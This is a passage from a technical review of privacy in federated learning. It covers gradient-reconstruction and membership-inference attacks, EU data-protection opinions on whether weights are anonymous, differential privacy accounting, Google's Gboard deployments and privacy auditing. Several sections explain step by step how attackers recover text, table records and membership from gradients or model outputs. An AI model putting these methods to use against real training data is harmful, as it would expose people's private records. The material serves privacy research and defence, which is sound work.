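An obvious precaution for language models is to keep the embedding table's gradients from the server. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) assumes that participants do this, and an honest-but-curious server still recovers much of the text from the other layers' gradients.

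A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The attention layers, which let tokens influence each other, multiply these vectors by weight matrices. The gradient of such a matrix consists of mixtures of the token vectors, like the $(2.5, 4.0)$ above. A mixture does not identify the tokens directly, but all mixtures of two vectors lie in the plane that contains both vectors and the origin. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the vector of a token that was not in the text will almost never lie in that plane. An attacker can therefore test any candidate token by checking whether its vector lies in the plane. An earlier attack, DAGER, works this way but fails when small errors tilt the plane.

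TIGER starts from random vectors, moves them gradually towards the plane, and then picks the nearest token. It uses the planes of the first 15 layers at once. In models that read from left to right, it recovers one token at a time, because each position depends only on the tokens before it.

Kalikman and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open language model from Google, on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the overlap between the recovered and original tokens (the ROUGE-1 score), where 100 is a perfect match. Noise is the standard deviation of the random numbers added to each entry of the gradient.

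| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise 0.00005 | Noise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 39.7 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero with any noise. In a separate test, the model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. Noise that barely reduced accuracy therefore left a single passage largely readable. An attack might reach 20 largely by guessing common words, so the lowest scores are harder to interpret.

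The attack was weaker on EmbeddingGemma-300M, a model that reads a whole passage at once. On a batch of 16 passages, the attack scored 60.3 without noise and 22.3 with a tiny amount of noise. On one 256-token passage, it recovered many of the right tokens, but often in the wrong order.

All these tests use the gradient of one batch, and the attacker knows how many passages the batch contains and how long they are. The method also fails when the batch has about as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, because the mixtures then fill the whole space and every candidate fits.

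### Reconstructing tables of numbers

People can often tell whether a reconstructed photo or sentence looks right, but a made-up row of ages, working hours and incomes looks much like a real one. This uncertainty was a reason to think that tables of numbers leaked less. Diana and colleagues removed the uncertainty with an attack that checks its own results. The attack uses a malicious server that changes the weights it sends out but not the model's design.

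The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but different biases, so they switch on at different thresholds. Two neighbouring neurons respond to the same records except those between their thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's, as in the worked example, leaves only the gradients from those records.

The server also sends new random weights for the last layer in every round, which changes the error signals, to test whether a slice contains only one record. A slice that contains only $(2, 5)$ always produces a multiple of $(2, 5)$. If a slice contains two records, their error signals change by different amounts, so the mixture points in a new direction. The server keeps dividing such slices until each contains one record.

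In one test, the attack targeted a participant with 2,048 records of people's income and circumstances from a US survey. The participant trained a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer, using all its records as one batch. The server recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds with no false ones, including the incomes the model was supposed to predict. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

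The attack assumes that the participant takes a single training step per round, uses the weights without inspecting them, and returns in later rounds with the same data. A phone that joins once would give the server only a first, coarse set of slices, but a hospital that takes part in every round would give it all the rounds it needs.

### When the law treats weights as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so companies that share weights have a strong interest in calling them anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board answered no that December and told regulators to assess each model separately.

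The board says that a model designed to provide data about the people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For any other model to be anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood both that someone extracts personal data about those people directly from the model and that someone obtains such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. This has to hold "for any data subject", so a model that exposes even one person is not anonymous.

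Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the weights. Relevant factors include the cost and time involved, any extra information an attacker might have, and the available technology. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one anyone can download. The company must document its evidence. Withstanding known attacks doesn't show that a model would withstand others.

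If a model is not anonymous, whoever trains or uses it needs a legal basis for doing so. An organisation that adopts another's model should also check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully. In a federated group of hospitals, each hospital could therefore have legal duties over traces of other hospitals' patient data in the model it receives.

The opinion covers trained models and does not discuss the updates that participants send during training, but its reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to those updates. An update comes from one participant's data, arrives from a particular device and gives the server direct access to the weights. On the other hand, few people see an update, and the server can delete it within moments.

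*Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that the weights and gradients exchanged in federated learning, or the resulting models, are anonymous. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote it jointly with the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD). They advise whoever runs the system to ask at the outset whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the devices exchange. However, they consider sharing weights less risky than sharing the data, and they expect reconstruction to be impossible in most cases and to recover only a fraction of the data otherwise. The paper describes the technology and does not state EDPS policy.

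British guidance is similar. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) advises organisations to assess the risk that an attacker observes gradients, a single participant's update or changes in the model over time. These documents put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the weights are anonymous, but none of them classifies all weights as personal data.

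### Where reconstruction gets harder

Defenders of weight sharing reply that these attacks are weaker under real training conditions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed and tested the main types in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They judge search attacks the most practical, because these need no altered model or extra data, but found that they perform poorly. Attacks by a malicious server work better, but the researchers consider these easy for participants to detect.

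They also proved an upper limit on the error of a search attack, with a term that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values in each image. Going from one image to 16 multiplies that term by four, and going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies it by seven. This is only limited support for the idea that larger batches and images protect the data, because a higher limit allows a worse reconstruction without guaranteeing one. The theorem also assumes that the search has a single best answer and a smooth path to it, which is rarely true of neural networks.

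Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on single-step training worked even on large batches and on full-sized photos. For text, the effect of batch size depends on noise, since even slight noise hurt TIGER much more on eight passages than on one.

Training progress also reduces leakage. As a model improves, the gradients of different records become more alike, and Guo and colleagues show that this makes it harder to tell which records produced an update. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a model that was already 97.5% accurate before federated training began. Their server could list the classes of five sketches, but its reconstructions looked like typical members of each class rather than the private drawings, with a mean similarity of only 0.130, even though they had chosen sketches on which the model made large errors. When the server saw only the average of five or ten participants' updates,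 it estimated the number of sketches in each class with 75% accuracy, while guessing an equal number for every class would have scored 80%. The protection is weakest in the first rounds and for kinds of data that the model has not yet learned.

The remaining possible protection is local training steps. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary federated averaging resists search attacks by itself, but Baglin and colleagues' later scores on small images show that five local batches early in training do not protect reliably. Local steps also do not hide which embedding rows changed, and a participant with only a few short messages may take no more than one or two steps. The EDPB's test counts such people as much as everyone else, so evidence that reconstruction fails for a typical participant is not enough to establish that the weights are anonymous.

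## The case that sharing needs a proven limit on leakage

Some people argue that users should share weights only under a mathematical limit on leakage that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. They object that both sides of the dispute over reconstruction rely on attacks researchers have already tried, when a failed attack shows only that one method failed. For example, a little noise stopped the DAGER attack on text but not the newer TIGER.

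Adding noise does not by itself guarantee a limit on leakage. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the next-word prediction model in Google's Gboard keyboard. They recovered the words a user had typed with high accuracy, and enough of their order to rebuild sentences. Small training batches and noise added on the phone did not prevent this. To know in advance how much noise is enough, a designer must define how much leakage is acceptable and prove that the system stays within that limit.

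### The definition

Differential privacy supplies the definition. It compares training with Ana's data and training without it. The training procedure $M$ is deliberately random, so each dataset can lead to many possible models, some more probable than others. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets $d$ and $d'$ (here, with and without Ana) and any set $S$ of possible models,

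$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more probable Ana's data can make any outcome, and delta ($\delta$) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and training without Ana's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that completes "meet me at the" with the name of her clinic, training with her data has at most about a 2.7% chance, plus $\delta$. The inequality holds for every set of models, so it also holds for every test an attacker could run on the model, whatever else the attacker knows.

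The strength of the promise depends on how much the two datasets may differ. Record-level protection, which the US standards agency NIST calls *event-level privacy*, covers a difference of one event, such as a transaction or row. For a keyboard, that might be one typed word. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) argue that this is too weak for typing, since one person may contribute thousands of words and type a sensitive phrase several times. They use user-level protection, in which the second dataset lacks everything one user contributed.

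### Clipping, summing and adding noise

McMahan and colleagues built user-level protection into federated averaging. When the server adds the noise, each round changes as follows:

1. Each phone measures the length of its update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a fixed limit, called the clipping norm, the phone scales the whole update down to that limit.
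2. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds random noise to every weight of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the clipping norm times a chosen number, the noise multiplier. The server then divides by the number of users and changes the shared model.
3. The server adds the round's privacy cost to a running total.

With a clipping norm of 1, an update of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. An update of $(0.3, 0.4)$ has length 0.5, so it does not change.

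Suppose 1,000 users take part, the clipping norm is 1 and the noise multiplier is 5. Ana can change the sum by at most 1, so she can change the average by at most $1/1{,}000 = 0.001$. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 on each weight of the sum and 0.005 on each weight of the average. That standard deviation is five times the most Ana could change a weight, even if her whole update fell on it.

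Clipping also solves the problem that Ngo and colleagues found in unprotected sums, where small clues add up over a model's many weights. The limit of 0.001 applies to the length of Ana's entire contribution, so it doesn't grow with the number of weights. The averages with and without her data are at most $0.001/0.005 = 0.2$ standard deviations apart, however many weights the model has.

The added noise reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. The noise on the sum stays the same however many people join, so with 10,000 users the noise on each weight of the average is only 0.0005. With five hospitals it would be 1, which equals the maximum length that clipping allows for an entire update.

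The clipping norm must also be chosen carefully, because a low norm distorts many updates and a high one requires more noise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, tried setting the norm automatically to the typical length of recent updates. This worked for British English, but a German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They found a fixed norm more robust.

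### Adding up the loss over many rounds

One noisy average reveals little about Ana, but an observer who collects many of them can average out the noise. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a convenient way to keep count. They start from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed result is with Ana's data than without it. The result is random, so the loss is too. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy) if

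$$D_\alpha\big(M(d)\,\|\,M(d')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 1.$$

Here $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the rare results that reveal the most. The privacy loss behaves like a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$, so a smaller $\rho$ means better protection.

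If one user can change a sum by at most $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, releasing the noisy sum costs $\rho = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. In the example this is $1/(2 \times 25) = 0.02$ for each round that Ana joins. The costs of successive rounds simply add up, and the total converts to epsilon by the formula

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The table applies both rules with $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The last column shows how often the best possible observer, starting from even odds, could correctly guess whether Ana took part. These values follow from the shape of the bell curve.

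| Rounds Ana joins | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ | Correct guesses, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 62% |
| 100 | 2 | 15.6 | 84% |

Adding the epsilons of 100 separate rounds would have given 138, so careful accounting allows far more training under the same privacy guarantee. The last two columns look inconsistent because epsilon describes nearly the worst outcome that chance could produce, while most outcomes leak much less.

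Random selection further reduces the privacy loss from each round, since an observer doesn't know whether Ana took part. McMahan and colleagues calculated the total epsilon for a million users and a noise multiplier of 1. With about 1,000 users chosen per round, it was 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million. With about 10,000 per round, it was 187 after a million rounds.

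They also measured the effect on accuracy, using a public dataset with 763,430 users. After 5,000 rounds, an unprotected language model predicted 17.62% of next words correctly, and a protected model with $\varepsilon = 4.6$ predicted 17.49%. The protected model needed about 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users instead of 100. With more noise, at $\varepsilon = 2.0$, accuracy fell to 16.33%.

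On real phones, the server cannot choose users at random, because it has to take whichever phones are available. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes how Google avoided this problem with an algorithm called DP-FTRL. Its privacy accounting relies on limiting how often each phone takes part, rather than on random selection. Each phone remembers which models it has helped to train and waits before it helps again. The server adds noise in one round and subtracts the same noise in a later one, so much of the noise cancels in the running total of updates, on which the model depends.

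### Who adds the noise

The server in this scheme sees the sum before adding noise, so users have to trust it. *Models Matter* (2024) calls this the central model of differential privacy and contrasts it with the local model, in which each person adds noise before sending anything. The central model exposes people if hackers or dishonest insiders reach the unprotected data.

Local noise removes that risk, but each user's noise must then hide that user on its own. If each of the 1,000 users in the example adds noise with standard deviation 5, the noise on the average is $5/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.158$ per weight, 32 times as much as when the server adds it once.

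In joint noise, also called distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation shows the server only the total. A share of 0.158 per phone gives total noise of 5 on the sum, the same as a trusted server would add.

| Who adds the noise | Whom Ana must trust | Noise per weight of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Each phone, enough for itself | Her own phone's software | 0.158 |
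| The server | The server, to add the noise and not to misuse what it sees | 0.005 |
| All phones together | The aggregation protocol, and the other phones to add their shares | 0.005 |

Joint noise looks best in the table, but it has worked less well in practice. Daly and colleagues report that Google used it for a model that selects text on Android phones. Because the system could not select phones at random, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, and Google had to rely on tests for memorised data instead. Daly and colleagues judge that server noise gives better accuracy. However, a user cannot check whether the server adds it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with protected hardware.

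Secure aggregation can be combined with noise added by the server. The server then never sees Ana's own update, but it sees the exact sum of the updates before adding noise, so the formal guarantee holds only against people who receive the model afterwards.

Decentralised learning has no server to add noise, so users usually add it locally, which greatly reduces accuracy. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, study two ways to reduce this loss. In the first, a single model travels at random from user to user. Chloe sees only the versions that reach her, so the guarantee covers what she in particular can learn about Ana, and its strength can differ between pairs of users. In the second, pairs of neighbours agree on noise that cancels when they average their models, much like the masks in secure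 aggregation, and each user also adds some independent noise. This protects Ana as long as the colluding users do not know all of her shared secrets. Li and colleagues contribute tighter privacy accounting, which proves the same guarantee with less noise and so improves accuracy.

### Google's keyboard models

Google's keyboard is the main test of whether proven limits work outside a laboratory. In 2020 Google began to clip model updates and add noise when training on phones, but without a meaningful formal guarantee. The first model with such a guarantee, announced by McMahan and Thakurta in February 2022, predicted the next word for Spanish typists. It had 1.3 million weights and trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round and each phone taking part at most once every 24 hours. The guarantee covered all the data on one device, with $\rho = 0.81$, or $\varepsilon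 = 8.9$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$.

By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty models this way. They first trained each model on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on private data. They then trained it on private data with a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round. Live tests compared the new models with the ones they replaced. Accuracy in the table is the share of predictions that matched the word the person finally typed.

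| Next-word model | Estimated phones (millions) | Most rounds one phone could join | $\rho$ | Change in accuracy | Model it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% | Word-count statistics |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 4 | 0.48 | +12.49% | Word-count statistics |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 3 | 0.35 | +0.48% | The 2022 model |
| English, US | 13 | 7 | 1.31 | +0.11% | Neural network without protection |
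| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% | Neural network without protection |

The last two rows are the fairest test of how much privacy protection reduces performance, since they compare neural networks with neural networks. People accepted the US English model's suggestions slightly less often than before, by 0.39%. The gains over word-count statistics mainly show that neural networks predict better. Portugal's model has the weakest guarantee because Portugal has the fewest phones, so each one had to take part more often. The Spanish model improved on the 2022 guarantee largely because phones waited six days between rounds instead of one.

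*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than thirty Gboard language models trained with differential privacy, in over seven languages and fifteen countries, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. It describes $\varepsilon = 10$ as reasonable for machine learning and $\varepsilon = 1$ as strong. The Brazilian Portuguese model reached 0.994 with an improved way of correlating the noise and more than 12,000 phones per round, with each phone taking part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model that it trains on users' data.

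### Noise against reconstruction

The keyboard results show that protected models can be useful, but they don't measure how well the protection resists a particular attack. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested protection against a search attack on gradients from a small network that reads handwritten digits. Without protection, the attack recovered a recognisable digit, with a structural similarity close to 1. With clipping and noise at $\varepsilon = 8$, it produced only visual noise.

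They measured the cost on a separate task, telling photos of hot dogs from photos of other food, where guessing would score 50%.

| Network | No protection | $\varepsilon = 50$ | $\varepsilon = 25$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained from scratch | 58.4% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2, pre-trained | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

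Training only the last layer of the pre-trained networks left fewer weights for the noise to disturb, so the noise lowered the best network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested a published variant that replaces clipping and noise with an extra penalty in the loss function. It was slightly more accurate than unprotected training on all three networks, but the attack recovered the digit as well as it did without protection. This puzzled them because the method was claimed to be differentially private. The attack probably succeeded because the penalty adds no randomness to the gradient, which the definition of differential privacy requires. A guarantee holds only for a procedure that actually clips gradients and adds noise.

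The small experiment attacked single gradients from small black-and-white images, and it protected each image rather than each user. The attack was also unstable and often failed on larger images even without noise, so its failure on noisy gradients is weak evidence by itself. Supporters of proven limits would say this is the reason to rely on the proof.

### Objections and replies

Differential privacy hides whether Ana took part, but not what is true of people like her. If a model learns from thousands of patients that a certain phrase often accompanies a certain illness, anyone who sees Ana type the phrase can infer that she may have the illness, even if she never contributed data. The guarantee still holds, because the model would be nearly the same with or without her data. Supporters reply that training is meant to learn general patterns and that no useful model could avoid it. This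 is fair for broad patterns, but less so for patterns about small groups whose members want to stay hidden.

Under Bun and Steinke's rules, a guarantee of $\rho$ for one person weakens to $k^2\rho$ for a group of $k$ people. At the 2022 keyboard level of $\rho = 0.81$, a family of four would have $\rho \approx 13$, or $\varepsilon \approx 48$. The same rule applies to a person with several devices, since Google's guarantee is for each device. Ana's phone and tablet together have $\rho = 4 \times 0.81 = 3.24$, or $\varepsilon \approx 21$.

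Critics also point out that the published epsilons are large. At 13.69, the highest value Google reported, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 880,000, so something with a one-in-a-million chance without Ana's data could become likely with it. McMahan and Thakurta reply that the 2020 US census used a weaker setting, $\rho = 2.63$. They also consider even a very large $\rho$ a substantial step forward, because it requires the system to limit each user's influence, and because better algorithms can later strengthen the guarantee without a redesign. Xu and Zhang add that audits suggest such models leak less than the worst case allows.

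The shape of the noise supports the defenders on this point. By the calculation in the table of rounds, an observer who starts from even odds could guess correctly at most 74% of the time at $\rho = 0.81$, and at most 83% of the time at $\rho = 1.86$, the weakest guarantee among the keyboard models. Neither figure is close to certainty, though 83% could be too high for a medical study.

A published figure can also leave out some of the privacy loss. Google reports $\rho$ for each model, but one phone may help train several. In Germany, the next-word model has $\rho = 0.48$ and the model that re-ranks candidate words has $\rho = 0.89$, so a phone that contributed fully to both has a total $\rho$ of 1.37. Xu and colleagues also say that they did not count a modest amount of preliminary tuning. They add that the guarantee covers only phones that follow the rules on how often to take part.

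Claims from different vendors are even harder to compare. NIST warns that a lack of standards makes it difficult to judge what a vendor's guarantee means, and has issued guidelines for evaluating such claims. Whether the guarantee protects a record or a user matters most for heavy users. A record-level $\rho$ of 0.001 is strong for a single typed word, but by the group rule it rises to $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ for someone who contributes 100 words, and to 1,000 for someone who contributes 1,000 words, which is no protection.

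User-level protection answers this objection where there are millions of users, and it suits federated learning because each phone already condenses its data into one update. But if each hospital counts as one user, a group of five would need the ruinous amount of noise calculated earlier. Protecting each patient instead would require far less noise, but the hospitals would have to treat all of a patient's scans as one contribution, including scans from other hospitals in the group.

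## Measuring how much weights reveal

A proven epsilon limits what any attack can learn from a model, but it doesn't measure how much a real attacker learns, and a model trained without noise has no such limit. Researchers therefore run attacks and score the results. The same attack on the same model can look harmless by one score and serious by another.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Exact match counts the records that an attacker recovered perfectly. It suits tables of numbers, such as the survey records that Diana and colleagues recovered. It is also strict, because if an attacker gets Ana's age wrong by one year and everything else in her record right, that record scores zero.

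Word overlap is a looser measure. Kalikman and colleagues used ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score that ignores word order. If Ana typed "meet me at the clinic" and the attacker recovers "meet me at the station", the score is 80 out of 100, although the attacker missed the only sensitive word. Recovering "clinic the at me meet" would score 100.

Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images patch by patch. It too can miss important details, such as the time shown on the clocks that Du and colleagues reconstructed.

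All three scores need a baseline, because an attacker with a good image generator or a list of common words can produce something plausible without seeing the update. Leakage is better measured by how much access to the update improves the score over that baseline. A large improvement proves leakage for the records attacked, but a small one proves little. An average over a batch can also hide one perfect copy among many failed reconstructions.

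### Scoring guesses about membership

Membership inference means deciding whether a model's training data included a given record, or a given user's data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) describes the standard test as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a new one. The attacker has to say which it is.

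The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set (a "member") when the model's loss on it is low, since training lowers the loss on training records. Against a CIFAR-10 model that classified 92% of new images correctly, this attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely members, only 48% were members. The attack could identify some images that were not in the training set, but it could not reliably identify any that were.

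An attack's average accuracy can hide the complete exposure of a few users. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both are 50.05% accurate, but the first completely exposes one user in a thousand and the second is practically useless.

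Another common score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It has the same weakness, because it also counts thresholds at which the attacker wrongly labels half of all non-members as members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly accuses, and reporting the true-positive rate, the share of members it catches. Their results for CIFAR-10 show how much the choice matters:

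| Attack | Accuracy | Members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss below a fixed threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss adjusted for each record's difficulty | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Guesses about unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood-ratio attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Among the first three attacks, the less accurate one always catches more members.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

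The last row is Carlini and colleagues' own attack, known as LiRA. A fixed threshold fails because records differ in difficulty. A model may have a low loss on a typical photo of a ship that it has never seen, and a high loss on an odd photo that it trained on. LiRA instead estimates how a model would treat one particular record in each case:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains many models, called shadow models, on random samples of it. Half of them train on the record in question.
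2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the confidence $p$ that it gives to the record's correct answer and converts it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Unlike the raw loss, these values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. The attacker queries the target model on the record and calculates how much more likely its answer is under the first curve than under the second.
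5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker answers "member".

Suppose models trained on the record give values around 5, models trained without it give values around 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target model is 99% confident, which converts to 4.6. That value is about 27 times as likely under the first curve, so the attacker has good evidence that the record was in the training set.

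LiRA needs only the model's answers, but it takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for each of their smaller datasets. Each record is in the training data of half of these models, so the same models can be used to test every record. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports 5.8 hours on one high-end graphics card for 64 copies of a small image network, and 932 hours for 127 copies of a language model with a billion weights. RMIA, a rival attack, takes less computation because it uses fewer models. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), LiRA is stronger when the attacker can train many models, but RMIA may be the better choice with about 16.

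In federated learning, the server may not need to train its own comparison models to infer whether a participant trained on a particular record. *United We Defend* (2026) describes an attack, FedMIA, that uses the other participants' updates as examples of models trained without the record. Secure aggregation would hide these individual updates from the server.

### How far to trust the detection rates

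High detection rates come partly from overfitting, in which a model fits its training records much better than new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified 10.3% of members when they trained the network as Carlini and colleagues had, 2.7% when they used stronger measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when they also started from a pre-trained network. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%, so these standard practices reduced leakage without lowering accuracy.

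Participants in federated learning often have little data, which makes overfitting more likely. In *CSVAR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured an AUC near 0.5 for moderately trained federated image models and 0.70 for heavily overfitted ones.

Jebreel and Sánchez also object that the membership game makes half of all candidates members, when real training sets usually contain a small part of the population. Suppose an attack that catches 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate tests 10,000 people. If 5,000 of them are members, it correctly flags 420 and wrongly flags 5, so nearly every accusation is right. If only 100 are members, it correctly flags about 8 and wrongly flags about 10. In their tests, LiRA also flagged quite different records when they repeated the whole experiment with new random seeds, so one run is weak evidence that any particular person is exposed. Its ranking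 of records by vulnerability was more stable.

Better attacks keep raising the estimates of how much weights leak. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the words that a language model predicts wrongly, because a model trained on a text still gives the correct words a raised probability there. Their attack identified 14.0% of training texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate, against 1.8% for earlier work, and needed no shadow models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compare losses over short stretches of text instead of averaging over the whole text. This raised the share of training texts identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%. Estimates based on the older attacks would have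 been several times too low.

### Testing for a whole user's data

A test for single records may miss a leak that matters to Ana, because a model can reveal that her data was used in training without giving away any one message. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) defines a test for this kind of leak. The attacker has some text that Ana wrote, not necessarily text used in training, and tries to determine whether the model was trained on any of her data. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker has the exact training record. For example, a colleague who has received a few of Ana's emails could run the test on a model trained on her other emails.

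Such a test can combine many weak clues. Suppose that training on Ana's data shifts the model's score on each of her messages by 0.3 standard deviations, which is too little to detect in one message. If the scores vary independently, the average over 25 messages shifts by $0.3 \times \sqrt{25} = 1.5$ of its own standard deviations, which is fairly easy to detect. A low detection rate for single records therefore does not imply a low rate for users. A positive result also does not prove that Ana's data was used, since the model may have trained on someone who writes like her or quotes her.

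### From a detection rate to a lower bound

The definition of differential privacy connects detection rates to epsilon. Let $S$ be the set of all models that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability that training with the record produces a model in $S$ is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability that training without it does so is the false-positive rate (FPR). With $\delta = 0$, which is called pure differential privacy, the definition becomes

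$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

An attack that identifies 5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate has a true-positive rate 50 times its false-positive rate, so epsilon is at least $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$. If $\delta$ is not zero, the ratio uses the true-positive rate minus $\delta$.

The formula also shows why accuracy understates leakage. LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% at a 0.1% false-positive rate implies an epsilon of at least $\ln 84 \approx 4.4$. Its accuracy of 63.8%, if its two error rates are equal, gives a lower bound of only $\ln(63.8/36.2) \approx 0.57$.

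An attack can only prove that epsilon is at least some value, because a better attack might reveal more leakage. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on epsilon, so the true value lies between the two. If an attack's lower bound exceeds the proven upper bound, either the proof is wrong or the software does not do what the proof assumes. If the lower bound is far below the upper bound, the attack may be weak or the proof may be too cautious, and the two bounds alone are not enough to tell which.

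### Auditing with planted records

To get a high lower bound on leakage, auditors plant easily memorised records, called canaries, in the training data. The direct method is to train a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a canary, and count how often an attacker can tell whether the canary was included.

One-run auditing takes much less compute. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and then guesses which canaries were included. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for such audits, gives the rule for $\delta = 0$: the number of correct guesses is stochastically no larger than if each were independently correct with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this probability is 73%, so an auditor who guesses 90 out of 100 correctly can reject a claim that $\varepsilon =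 1$ with high confidence. The auditor may skip canaries they are unsure about, which can improve the bound as long as enough guesses remain.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes the first audits of this kind as loose, meaning their lower bounds fell well short of the proven values. One reason is that canaries in the same run interfere with one another, making each harder to detect. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) design canaries to reduce this effect, using as little as a hundredth of the computation of earlier designs.

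Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, measured the gap between the two bounds. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with a proven epsilon of 8 and compared three one-run auditors:

| Auditor | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no guesses, original analysis | about 3.3 |
| Yes-or-no guesses, improved analysis | about 4.7 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | about 6.7 |

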